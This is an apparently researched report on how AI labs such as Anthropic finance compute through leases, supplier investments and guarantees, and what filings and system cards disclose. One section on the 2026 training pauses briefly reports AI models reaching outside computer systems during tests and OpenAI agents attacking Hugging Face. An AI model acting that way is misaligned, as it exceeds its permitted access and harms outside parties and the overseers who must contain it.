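The usual reply to the worry about take-or-pay contracts is that a lab that stops training a model can use the same chips to answer customers' requests. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource" and has more demand than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Its software can also spread work across all the types of chip it uses.

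A lab can shift only as much computing to paying customers as it uses for research. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. If it moved all its research chips to paying customers, it could serve about three and a half times as much paid work. Its revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, far less than it would need to fill that capacity in a month.

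A pause in one training run is a more realistic case. If the run used a tenth of the research compute, moving those chips would give paying customers about 25% more capacity. A company with unmet demand could probably sell that extra capacity. It could also use the chips for safety tests or smaller experiments. Ending the pause might be harder, because Anthropic would have to take capacity away from customers who had come to rely on it.

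Whether a laboratory can move its chips to serving customers during a pause also depends on why it paused. If it is worried about theft of a new model, it can keep selling its old ones. If it has found dangerous behaviour in a model that customers already use, running that model on more chips would make the problem worse.

### The pauses of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work in 2026 despite their large commitments. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. It wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Separately, after four of its models reached outside computer systems during tests, it suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model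 learns by trial and error.

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, which the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

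| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pre-training of a new frontier model | More than a month |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks, by Anthropic's account in August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | From September, until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |

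OpenAI's September pause fits least well with the idea that chips can simply switch to serving customers, because it also covered some inference. OpenAI could still run less capable models, or its best ones without tools, but many customers pay for agents that need tools.

News accounts of these pauses do not report that either company considered the cost of idle compute. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, NDTV reported. The newsletter writer thezvi similarly reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. On this evidence, fear of falling behind competitors is a stronger reason not to pause than the cost of idle compute.

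Fixed payments did not prevent the pauses, but most of the payments were not yet due. Anthropic's research computing cost about $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, its five largest deals average about $103 billion a year. If research kept its two-thirds share, it would cost about $5.7 billion a month at that rate. A pause in 2028 would be a much better test of the payments' effect, especially if Anthropic's sales had grown more slowly than it expected.

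Lenders could make a safety pause easier by accepting a lease clause that lets Anthropic pay only the interest on the debt during the pause and adds the missed month to the end of the lease. At AI XPV's full size, this would cut the monthly payment from about $680 million, the estimated rent, to about $170 million. Lenders would then hold slightly older chips as security. They would also worry that a laboratory short of cash might call a commercial problem a safety pause, so an outside evaluator would probably have to confirm the reason. No such clause appears in public accounts of Anthropic's leases.

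### Suppliers that own shares in the laboratory

Google is Anthropic's supplier, its competitor, the guarantor of its Fluidstack sites and one of its largest shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Google would own 13.7% of the company and Amazon 14.7% after the public share sale in November. The two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

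Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can vote to stop a pause or replace the managers who ordered it. Anthropic's founders control most ordinary decisions through a single share with 50.1% of the voting power, thezvi notes. Google and Amazon have more influence through the money they have promised and the conditions attached to it.

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to The New York Times' *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* noted that the companies did not explain the milestones at the time. The agreements that Anthropic filed in October show that Google can make the $30 billion depend on revenue targets, but Rijo reports that Anthropic redacted the targets.

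A revenue target rewards sales but not caution. If a laboratory missed a target because it delayed a model for two months, it could lose the money or have to wait for it just when its sales were weaker than planned. This pressure is probably modest for Anthropic as long as its cash is more than four times the $30 billion. It would be much greater for a smaller laboratory that needed the next payment to cover its rent.

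Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the public offer price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, every dollar Google spent under the option would reduce by one dollar the $20 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic could still issue to it. Google was one of seven technology companies that agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale.

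Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in three payments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. This encourages Anthropic to take on more compute, but pausing a training run would not affect the payments if the chips still arrived on time. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion and may invest $20 billion more, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts the amount already invested at about $18 billion. These figures are consistent if Amazon has paid the first $5 billion of the $20 billion.

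The filed agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12%, which seems to conflict with the reported 14.7%. The two percentages may count shares differently. For example, Bloomberg calculated in October that Amazon held roughly 9% if all the shares Anthropic might issue in future, such as those promised to employees, were included. Amazon would own about 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it "has elected not to waive" the cap. That wording suggests that Amazon could waive the cap, so the cap may not protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake.

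Amazon now has more money at stake as a shareholder than as a supplier. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $158 billion at the offer price, while Anthropic has to spend $110 billion with it over ten years, much of which will cover Amazon's costs. If a pause caused Anthropic's shares to fall by 10%, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. A serious accident with Claude could cost it far more. Amazon therefore has reasons to oppose both a long pause and reckless development, and we can't tell from the contracts which would matter more to it.

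Google's position is even more mixed. A pause at Anthropic could win customers for Gemini, but it could also reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic and make Google more likely to have to pay on its building guarantees. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also keep a fee when they sell Claude through their cloud services. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned investors that the three companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

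### Chip makers that lend to their customers

Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion is unusual because Anthropic will never receive the money in cash. It can use the loan only to cover the quarterly fees that one of its subsidiaries owes Broadcom for leased equipment, by giving Broadcom notes that promise payment later.

The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Every quarter, the interest joins the debt and starts to earn interest too. After five years without repayment, $1 billion of rent would grow to:

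$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

At 13%, the debt would reach about $1.90 billion.

The notes could make a pause easier to afford. If Anthropic could use them for all of the $2.1 billion monthly rent, they would cover about 20 months. But the debt would be expensive, and a default could restrict Anthropic's access to the notes when it most needed them. Reuters reports that Anthropic has also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

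Broadcom benefits if Anthropic keeps expanding. Anthropic is likely to become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, and if Broadcom converts the notes into Anthropic shares, those shares could gain value. Anthropic acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in its prospectus and warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit Anthropic's access to compute.

Nvidia supports its customers on an even larger scale. In August 2026 it announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may guarantee part of the chips' residual value, but accounts of the limit differ. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Calls Nvidia’s $500B Wall Street Tie-Up A ‘Sign Of Desperation’* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote of support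 for up to 25% of "an opportunity", while its *Michael Burry Calls Nvidia’s $500B AI Financing Plan A ‘Wall Street Stunt’* describes a guarantee of up to 25% of the residual value.

In the earlier example of $10 billion of chips with a residual value of $3 billion, Nvidia could owe up to $2.5 billion if the 25% applies to the whole project, but only $750 million if it applies to the residual value. Either way, Nvidia would guarantee a smaller share than Broadcom does in its deals for Anthropic. Huang said that lenders would still assess each project themselves.

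### The charge of circular finance

In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. One worry is that the supplier's revenue then overstates real demand. Another is that losses can spread, because if the customer fails, the supplier could lose its sales, its investment and the money behind its guarantees all at once.

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, has applied this criticism to VCI, the fund that leases Nvidia chips to xAI. He says Nvidia put $1.9 billion into the fund and recorded $5.4 billion of revenue when the fund bought its chips. He called the deal "fugazi", slang for fake, according to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Calls Elon Musk-Nvidia AI Deal 'Fugazi'*.

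Burry is also concerned about who bears the risk. Apollo sold the other $3.5 billion as debt to its insurer Athene, which sells retirement annuities. According to MEXC's *Nvidia Valor GPU deal under fire*, Burry argues that VCI has only one customer and that newer chips could make its equipment much less valuable before the five-year lease ends.

Michael Burry compares the AI infrastructure market with computer leasing in the late 1960s. Leasing companies bought IBM mainframes and assumed the machines would earn money for eight years, while IBM assumed four. The mainframes kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM introduced a better model. Shares in the leasing companies had fallen by roughly 80% by 1970, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. Burry has a financial interest in this argument because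 he owns options that gain value if Nvidia's shares fall.

By Burry's own figures, Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the VCI purchase. The rest came from lenders who expect xAI to pay rent, so calling the whole sale "fake" is too strong. Pogled.info's *Кой финансира AI революцията?* reports that Burry does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It also reports a reply from the research firm Futuriom, which thinks he probably exaggerates the danger to Athene's customers because they do not own the chips or directly bear the risk.

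In the Broadcom announcement, chief executive Hock Tan argued that the $63 billion North Star deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI computing. As with Big Sky, though, the junior loan is better evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the senior loans that Broadcom guarantees.

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence, at least for Anthropic, against the charge that suppliers' investments return to them as payment for chips. In the first half of 2026 customers paid it $16.3 billion, almost twice its $8.9 billion bill for compute. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion, so most of the money from Google, Amazon and its other investors had not gone back to suppliers. Some of Claude's customers are start-ups that also spend investors' money, but Anthropic clearly has a large business outside this circular financing.

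That reply may not hold for the next few years, because Anthropic's commitments are growing much faster than its past spending. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looks like a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough revenue to support it. Investors have also grown more worried about Nvidia. The cost of insuring its debt against default more than doubled between late May and August 2026, to about $80,000 a year for every $10 million of debt.

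If revenue fell short, these connections would make it harder for a lab to pause a major project. A pause could alarm the lab's lenders and its suppliers' lenders, and the suppliers might then delay chips or raise their prices. The lab's managers might reasonably fear that pausing for a few weeks would do lasting damage to their access to compute.

### Antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities began studying these relationships before most of the large leases existed. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

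*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, an FTC staff report published in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had received shares in the laboratories or rights to part of their revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted or to limit whom the laboratory worked with. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a laboratory to change suppliers, give cloud companies sensitive information and reduce other developers' access to compute. They did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

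Other authorities have mostly not intervened in the partnerships. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it had no grounds for a full merger investigation into either Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic. It reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. That month, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped its proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies and instead asked for advance notice of future investments.

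Anthropic still lists antitrust as a risk, and told investors that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted scrutiny and could attract more, according to Hindustan Times. Merger law is poorly suited to the pressures described here because it mainly concerns whether one company can control another. Google and Amazon have no votes at Anthropic, but a revenue target or a minimum payment can influence its decisions without giving either company control.

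Competition law could also discourage laboratories from pausing together. A laboratory that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals while it keeps paying for its chips. A pause by all the leading laboratories would reduce that risk, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products could look like illegal collusion. The laboratories would probably want a government to approve or require the pause before they agreed to it.

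## What companies disclose about leased chips

Most of what outsiders know about chip leases comes from documents that companies publish for investors. US accounting rules require Anthropic, Broadcom and Google each to report their own part of a deal, so readers have to combine several companies' filings to understand the whole. The filings show fairly well who owes money to whom, but include almost nothing about what the chips compute.

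Once a lease has begun, the user normally records an asset (the right to use the chips) and a liability (the rent it still owes). The debt of the vehicle that bought the chips may stay off the user's balance sheet. News reports often describe the leased chips themselves as "off balance sheet", which can wrongly suggest that they do not appear in the user's accounts at all.

### Four accounting rules

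The main rules come from the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which US companies follow.

| Rule | Who follows it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ASC 810 | A company with an interest in a vehicle | Add the whole vehicle to its own accounts if it both controls the vehicle and shares in its results |
| ASC 842 | A tenant | Record an asset and a liability when a lease begins |
| ASC 460 | A guarantor | State the most it could have to pay |
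| ASC 606 | A seller | Report the total value of what it has promised customers and not yet delivered |

ASC 810 applies to variable interest entities, which other companies control through contracts more than through voting shares. As capefearadvisors explains, the test is whether a company both directs the activities that matter most to the entity's financial results and is exposed to the entity's losses or entitled to its benefits. A company that meets both conditions adds all of the entity's assets and debts to its own. Others with an interest in the entity only have to describe that interest.

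Apollo is more likely than Anthropic or Broadcom to put AI XPV on its books, because Apollo's lending business owns the equity. Anthropic is a tenant, and a tenant that pays a fixed rent doesn't usually share in the owner's gains and losses. It would if it had promised that the racks would hold their value, or could buy them at a low fixed price. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion, but its known rights over the racks begin only after a default. capefearadvisors suggested watching Apollo's later reports to see whether they include AI XPV.

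Under ASC 842, a lease begins when the owner makes the asset available, which can be long after the parties sign. In July 2026 TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts at Hawesville, Kentucky, worth roughly $19 billion. TeraWulf will deliver the space in late 2027 and early 2028. Until then the lease adds little or nothing to the liabilities on Anthropic's balance sheet, and readers have to look for it in the notes to the accounts.

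When the lease begins, Anthropic will record the present value of the rent, which is less than the total because money due in 20 years is worth less than money due now. With equal yearly payments and an interest rate of 8%, the calculation would be:

$19 billion ÷ 20 = $0.95 billion a year

$0.95 billion × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ $9.3 billion

A $19 billion commitment would therefore become a liability of about half that size. The difference is smaller for a five-year chip lease. The rent estimated earlier for AI XPV's racks totals $40.9 billion, and its present value at a discount rate of 8.5% would be about $32 billion. Anthropic would record this liability in stages as the racks arrived, adding roughly $2 billion for an average batch. Outsiders could roughly estimate how much equipment had arrived from the rise in Anthropic's lease liabilities, if they could separate the chip leases from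 the building leases.

A laboratory's accounts can show less about chips it uses through a cloud service than about chips it leases. A contract counts as a lease only if the customer controls the use of particular equipment. An ordinary cloud supplier chooses the machines and can replace them, so the customer records no lease liability and reports a purchase commitment in the notes to its accounts. For this reason, Anthropic's promise to spend $110 billion with Amazon could be almost entirely absent from its balance sheet, even though it is several times the price of AI XPV's racks.

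A right to cancel can also reduce the liability a company reports. If Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX count as leases, the liability would normally cover only the period that Anthropic can't cancel or is reasonably certain to use, so it could be far smaller than the published maximum of $120.5 billion.

### AI XPV in the companies' filings

Broadcom has disclosed in a filing that its maximum exposure to AI XPV is $29 billion. Press reports had put the guarantee at $30 billion to $31 billion and said the exact limit was undisclosed.

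Broadcom has been less consistent about names. In an April filing, it named Anthropic as the user of 3.5 GW of TPU capacity but referred to the companies that might arrange the money only as "operational and financial partners". In its June quarterly report, it named Apollo in one place and still called Anthropic "a customer", although it had named both companies when it publicly announced the financing. capefearadvisors could not tell whether a confidentiality agreement or ordinary habit explained the difference.

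Google's disclosure is harder to use because it combines Anthropic's contracts with those of other customers, as ASC 606 allows, without a breakdown by customer. The combined cloud backlog was $462.3 billion, the value of services and hardware that customers had ordered but not yet received. Google's finance chief told analysts that the backlog included sales of TPU hardware.

Estimates of Anthropic's share of the backlog vary widely. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had committed about $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years, which would be 43% of the backlog. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave a minimum of $111.1 billion, or 24%. Google's sales of TPUs to Broadcom for Anthropic's use may explain part of the gap. Broadcom has reported $128 billion of purchase commitments through 2028, nearly all of it for Google's TPUs, according to people who spoke to the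 Financial Times.

A company can also leave out details that are too small to matter to its own investors, so a very large company may have to publish less about a deal than a small one would. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026 and reported changes in the stake's value within a broader line of its accounts. Destiny Tech100, an investment fund, named Anthropic in its filings because its interest, though worth only $134 million, made up about 18% of its assets.

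Apollo and its insurance business, Athene, report their debt investments by type of security, so readers can see the total for each type but can't identify the AI XPV notes.

| Company | How it refers to Anthropic in filings | Figure it has filed |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | By name for the chip supply; "a customer" for the financing | Maximum exposure of $29 billion |
| Google | Unnamed within the cloud backlog | Total backlog of $462.3 billion |
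| Apollo and Athene | Unnamed within types of security | Totals for each type |
| Anthropic | Reports its own obligations as the tenant | Lease and purchase commitments |

The parties announced the deal's $35 billion total, but the split into three tranches, most of the interest rates and the $0.8 billion of equity come from press reports. These figures changed as the deal took shape. *Anthropic's S-1*, which Augment wrote in June, put the A2 tranche at $25 billion, while later accounts put it at $24 billion.

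Before October 2026, Anthropic had filed nothing publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings by other organisations between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, mostly from investment funds that held a stake in it.

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October added the tenant's side. Anthropic published a chip lease and the agreement for Broadcom's $42 billion of notes.

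CNA, which reported on an earlier draft of the filing, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) both describe Anthropic's obligations as leases and purchases, which fits the expectation that it is only the tenant. Neither reports that Anthropic has added AI XPV's assets and debt to its own accounts. The notes on leases and variable interest entities in Anthropic's financial statements should show whether it has.

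### Google's $44 billion of guarantees

Google has backed ten data-centre projects with a combined capacity of 2.4 GW, according to Financial Times sources cited by The Decoder. It could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, but it has recorded a liability of $815 million.

Google's recorded liability is 1.9% of its maximum exposure. ASC 460 requires a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, without subtracting anything it might recover afterwards. The guarantor also records a liability when it makes the guarantee, generally based on what the guarantee is worth at that time. If a default is unlikely, that value can be a small fraction of the maximum.

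Even so, $815 million looks low compared with what the guarantees appear to save the developers. The median borrowing rate is 7.1% for Google-backed projects and 9.3% for neoclouds that rely on Nvidia chips. A gap of 2.2 percentage points would save about $330 million a year on the $15 billion of bonds for the Fluidstack sites. The two groups of borrowers differ in other ways, so Google's guarantee probably does not explain the whole gap. Timing may also matter, because Google's support does not cover the construction period.

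The $44 billion maximum is more useful than the recorded liability for judging how a failure at Anthropic would spread. Many of the sites depend on Anthropic, so the guarantees would probably come due together.

### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. They differ partly because Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its October prospectus. National Law Review found that the table was also blank in the first confidential draft and five amendments to it.

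Reporters instead added up the contracts that Anthropic described elsewhere in the prospectus. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. MarketWatch reached the same figure, according to IBTimes UK. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) totals about $637 billion from contracts with seven named suppliers. Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a slightly higher total from a later version.

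| Total | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners in a confidential draft | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus later capacity | Forlini |
| About $637 billion | 26 October | Seven named suppliers | Kahawatungu |
| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | A press tally of contracts in the prospectus | Muppidi and Hirsch |
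| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own table of leases and purchase commitments | National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | November | An updated total of long-term leases and purchase commitments | Mint |

New and larger contracts explain much of the increase. Between the September draft and the October prospectus, the maximum for SpaceX rose by $36 billion and the figure for Google by about $3 billion. The October prospectus also listed up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Adding these amounts to $518 billion and subtracting $20 billion for AMD, which is not among Kahawatungu's seven suppliers, gives about $624 billion, close to Kahawatungu's total.

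The $807 billion tally may also include capacity that Anthropic expects to use later. Forlini reports $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Putting AMD's $20 billion back into Kahawatungu's $637 billion and adding Forlini's upper figure of $150 billion gives exactly $807 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch do not show how they calculated their total, so the match could be a coincidence.

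Anthropic's own table differs from the press tally in that it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments. This looks like an updated estimate for the later capacity in Forlini's article. If so, the press tally without that capacity would be about $657 billion, and Anthropic's table would include about $238 billion that the reporters did not count. That $238 billion is most likely made up of long building leases and smaller supply contracts.

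Some details still conflict. National Law Review gives purchase commitments as $313.8 billion in one place and $320 billion in another, so leases would account for between $575 billion and $582 billion. Forlini dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, although Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026. The December date may be that of a set of accounts rather than of the contracts.

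The totals also show little about when the money is due or whether Anthropic can avoid paying it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), more than $70 billion falls due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. As noted earlier, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in commitments that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. The remaining $682 billion or so is more firmly committed.

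Adding up different companies' figures would count the same chips several times. AI XPV owes $34.5 billion for its racks, Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of that debt, and Anthropic may pay about $41 billion in rent to cover it. These figures total more than $104 billion, but the hardware cost about $35 billion. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes would not add to Anthropic's rent, because they are a way of paying it.

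### Five companies compared

The table compares what outsiders can learn from each company's filings and announcements, and includes important details from its suppliers. "Guarantor" here includes a company that has promised to cover a loss on a building.

| Item | Anthropic | SpaceX | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Names its main suppliers, but not always the legal owners | Presents Colossus as its own; VCI's share is unclear | Names its main cloud partners | Owns most of its chips | Owns most of its chips |
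| User of the chips | Anthropic | Named Anthropic in its prospectus; later wrote "Customer B" | OpenAI | Gives no full split between DeepMind and cloud customers | Gives no full split between its laboratory and other products |
| Location | Some sites; landlords name others | Names Colossus 1 and 2 | Names several Stargate sites | Names data centres, but not the chips in each | Names its large campuses |
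| Quantity | Mainly dollars, with some figures in gigawatts | Chip counts for Colossus | Total gigawatts | No full count of TPUs | Occasional totals for GPUs |
| Termination terms | Summaries and partly blacked-out contracts | 90-day exit, but not the full contract | Mostly unpublished | Mostly unpublished | Outline terms for the Hyperion buildings |
| Guarantor | Acknowledges support from suppliers | None known | Nvidia, according to news reports | Google backs other companies' leases | Meta backs the value of Hyperion |

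SpaceX published unusually clear information about Anthropic's use of Colossus, including the price, the two sites and the exit terms. But its first quarterly accounts after the deal refer to the customer only as "Customer B", so readers need the earlier prospectus to identify it as Anthropic.

OpenAI has announced many partners and sites, but it is still private, so it does not have to file accounts with the SEC. The writer Ed Zitron made its 2025 financial statements public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but chief executive Sam Altman said it delayed the listing to deal with safety concerns, Business Today reported.

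Meta has disclosed more about who bears the risk of a building than about who uses the chips inside. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture for the Hyperion campus, with 80% held by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages. Meta announced that it would lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also promised a capped payment if it left and the campus had lost too much value. The venture owns the buildings and long-lived equipment such as power and cooling systems, and its terms do not show which of Meta's teams will use the chips.

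Suppliers also disclose more about some customers than others. In 2025 CoreWeave named Meta in an SEC filing about a contract worth up to $14.2 billion. It named Anthropic in a press release about an April 2026 deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's SEC filings for 2026. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, but referred to its chip deal with Anthropic only as an "amended commercial arrangement".

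TeraWulf named Anthropic in its filing on the Kentucky lease but did not name the guarantor. It said only that it expected a company with investment-grade credit to support the payments.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A private company can choose what to announce. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) published a short notice that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. The notice contained nothing about the company's chips or debts. In October Anthropic had to publish a full prospectus, because US rules require a company to make its filing and earlier drafts public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

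Publishing the drafts lets outsiders see what changed during the SEC's review. In its first draft, Anthropic grouped its obligations into property leases, infrastructure equipment leases and non-cancellable purchase commitments. In the October version, it grouped them into operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments. The new categories follow the accounting rules more closely, but they make it harder to separate obligations for chips from those for buildings. A finance lease resembles buying an asset with borrowed money, and a chip lease could count as one if it covers most of the equipment's useful life or if the rent covers nearly all of the purchase price.

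A company that sells shares to the public must also file contracts that are important to its business. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the October prospectus. SEC rules let it redact information that it treats as confidential and that is not important to investors ("material"). Rijo reports that Anthropic redacted the price per pod of chips and the units of capacity that determine when Amazon must provide money. These redactions are separate from the blank obligations table, which Anthropic later completed.

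A company that goes public can also disclose another company's contracts. SpaceX published the terms of its deal with Anthropic in May, five months before Anthropic's prospectus appeared.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so it now has to publish quarterly and annual accounts and report major new contracts promptly. Its first annual report should also include an outside auditor's opinion on the most difficult parts of the accounts, known as "critical audit matters". Auditors of large public companies must identify these matters in annual reports, but do not have to do so in a prospectus. "Emerging growth companies" are exempt, but Anthropic left the box for that status empty on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the exemption should not apply. Cape Fear Advisors expect long leases and the treatment of the chip-owning vehicle to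 be among the hardest accounting questions.

Companies also disclose supply risks to investors. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), Anthropic warned that some suppliers depend on outside financing and credit support, and that it might receive its chips late or not at all if that support became unavailable. Investors can learn from such a warning that a signed contract may not produce a working data centre, but not which site would be affected.

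Companies that list their shares can still report combined figures without naming the customers behind them. Anthropic disclosed that five customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but Muppidi and Hirsch note that it did not name them.

### What system cards say about hardware

Laboratories publish system cards, or model cards, to describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. These cards would be a natural place to say where a model was trained, but through 2025 the largest laboratories did not consistently do so.

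In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding details of the hardware and training compute because of competition and safety. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 named Amazon's and Google's clouds as sources of hardware, but did not give the number of chips or their locations. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described training on several 8,960-chip pods of TPUv5p processors across more than one data centre, but did not name the sites.

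Developers tend to publish more when they release a model for others to download. OpenAI's 2025 card for its open model gpt-oss-120b gave a figure of 2.1 million H100-hours. An outsider can turn that into a rough estimate of training compute. The H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation:

2.1 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

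This figure is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest duties. OpenAI did not say who owned or operated the H100s, so a regulator would have had to ask OpenAI which supplier's records to check the figure against.

The EU AI Act requires more detail, but most of it is not public. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used for training, the training time and the energy consumed, and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. On a form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report training time in both calendar days and days of hardware use. The form also covers cases where a developer can't estimate its energy use because the company providing the chips has not supplied the data.

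Neither the documents required by the act nor the form has to identify the chips' legal owner or the companies whose staff could administer the machines. California's SB 53 also does not require these details in the report that developers publish before releasing a new frontier model.

### Gaps between investor and safety disclosure

A reader of both kinds of document can learn what Anthropic owes for a block of chips and how it tested a model, but usually can't match the chips to the model.

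| Question | Investor filings | System cards and EU documentation |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the laboratory owe for computing? | Usually, if it is a listed company | No |
| How much computing did a model's training use? | No | EU documentation does; system cards only sometimes |
| Which companies' chips trained the model? | No | Sometimes a supplier's name, rarely the legal owner |
| Which companies' staff could administer the machines? | Rarely | No |
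| Where did training take place? | Names of some sites, but not the models trained there | Rarely |
| Which suppliers run the finished model for users? | Names of major suppliers | Sometimes, but seldom with amounts |

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to showing how the company uses its chips. It splits the $8.9 billion cost of computing in the first half of 2026 between research and serving users. But Tom's Hardware notes that the prospectus does not break down capacity by chip type or give it in gigawatts. A reader can't tell from these figures whether a particular Claude model was trained on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs or SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs.

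Investor rules are a poor substitute for safety reporting, partly because what must be disclosed depends on its financial importance. Suppose Google rented 20,000 Blackwell chips to a small laboratory. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $800 million, less than 0.2% of Google's cloud backlog, so Google would probably have no reason to tell investors about the customer. Yet at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state safety laws, in about 65 days.

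A laboratory could close much of the disclosure gap by attaching a short record to each frontier model. It would list the companies that supplied and operated the chips, the countries where the chips were located, and the number of chip-hours from each. It would also state whether the operators' staff could have read the model's weights, or whether confidential computing prevented this. For models in use, quarterly totals would be enough, since the laboratory may move requests between suppliers many times a day.

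The strongest objection to publishing this record is security. A thief could learn which building held an unreleased model, and competitors could learn how much computing a laboratory had used. The laboratory could instead give the full record to a regulator and publish only the suppliers' names and the countries after the model's release. The regulator could then compare the chip-hours with the operators' own records.

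Anthropic should be able to collect the information without much difficulty. Its software already assigns work to chips across its suppliers, so the company needs to know where its models run. Its investors and the public cannot see this.
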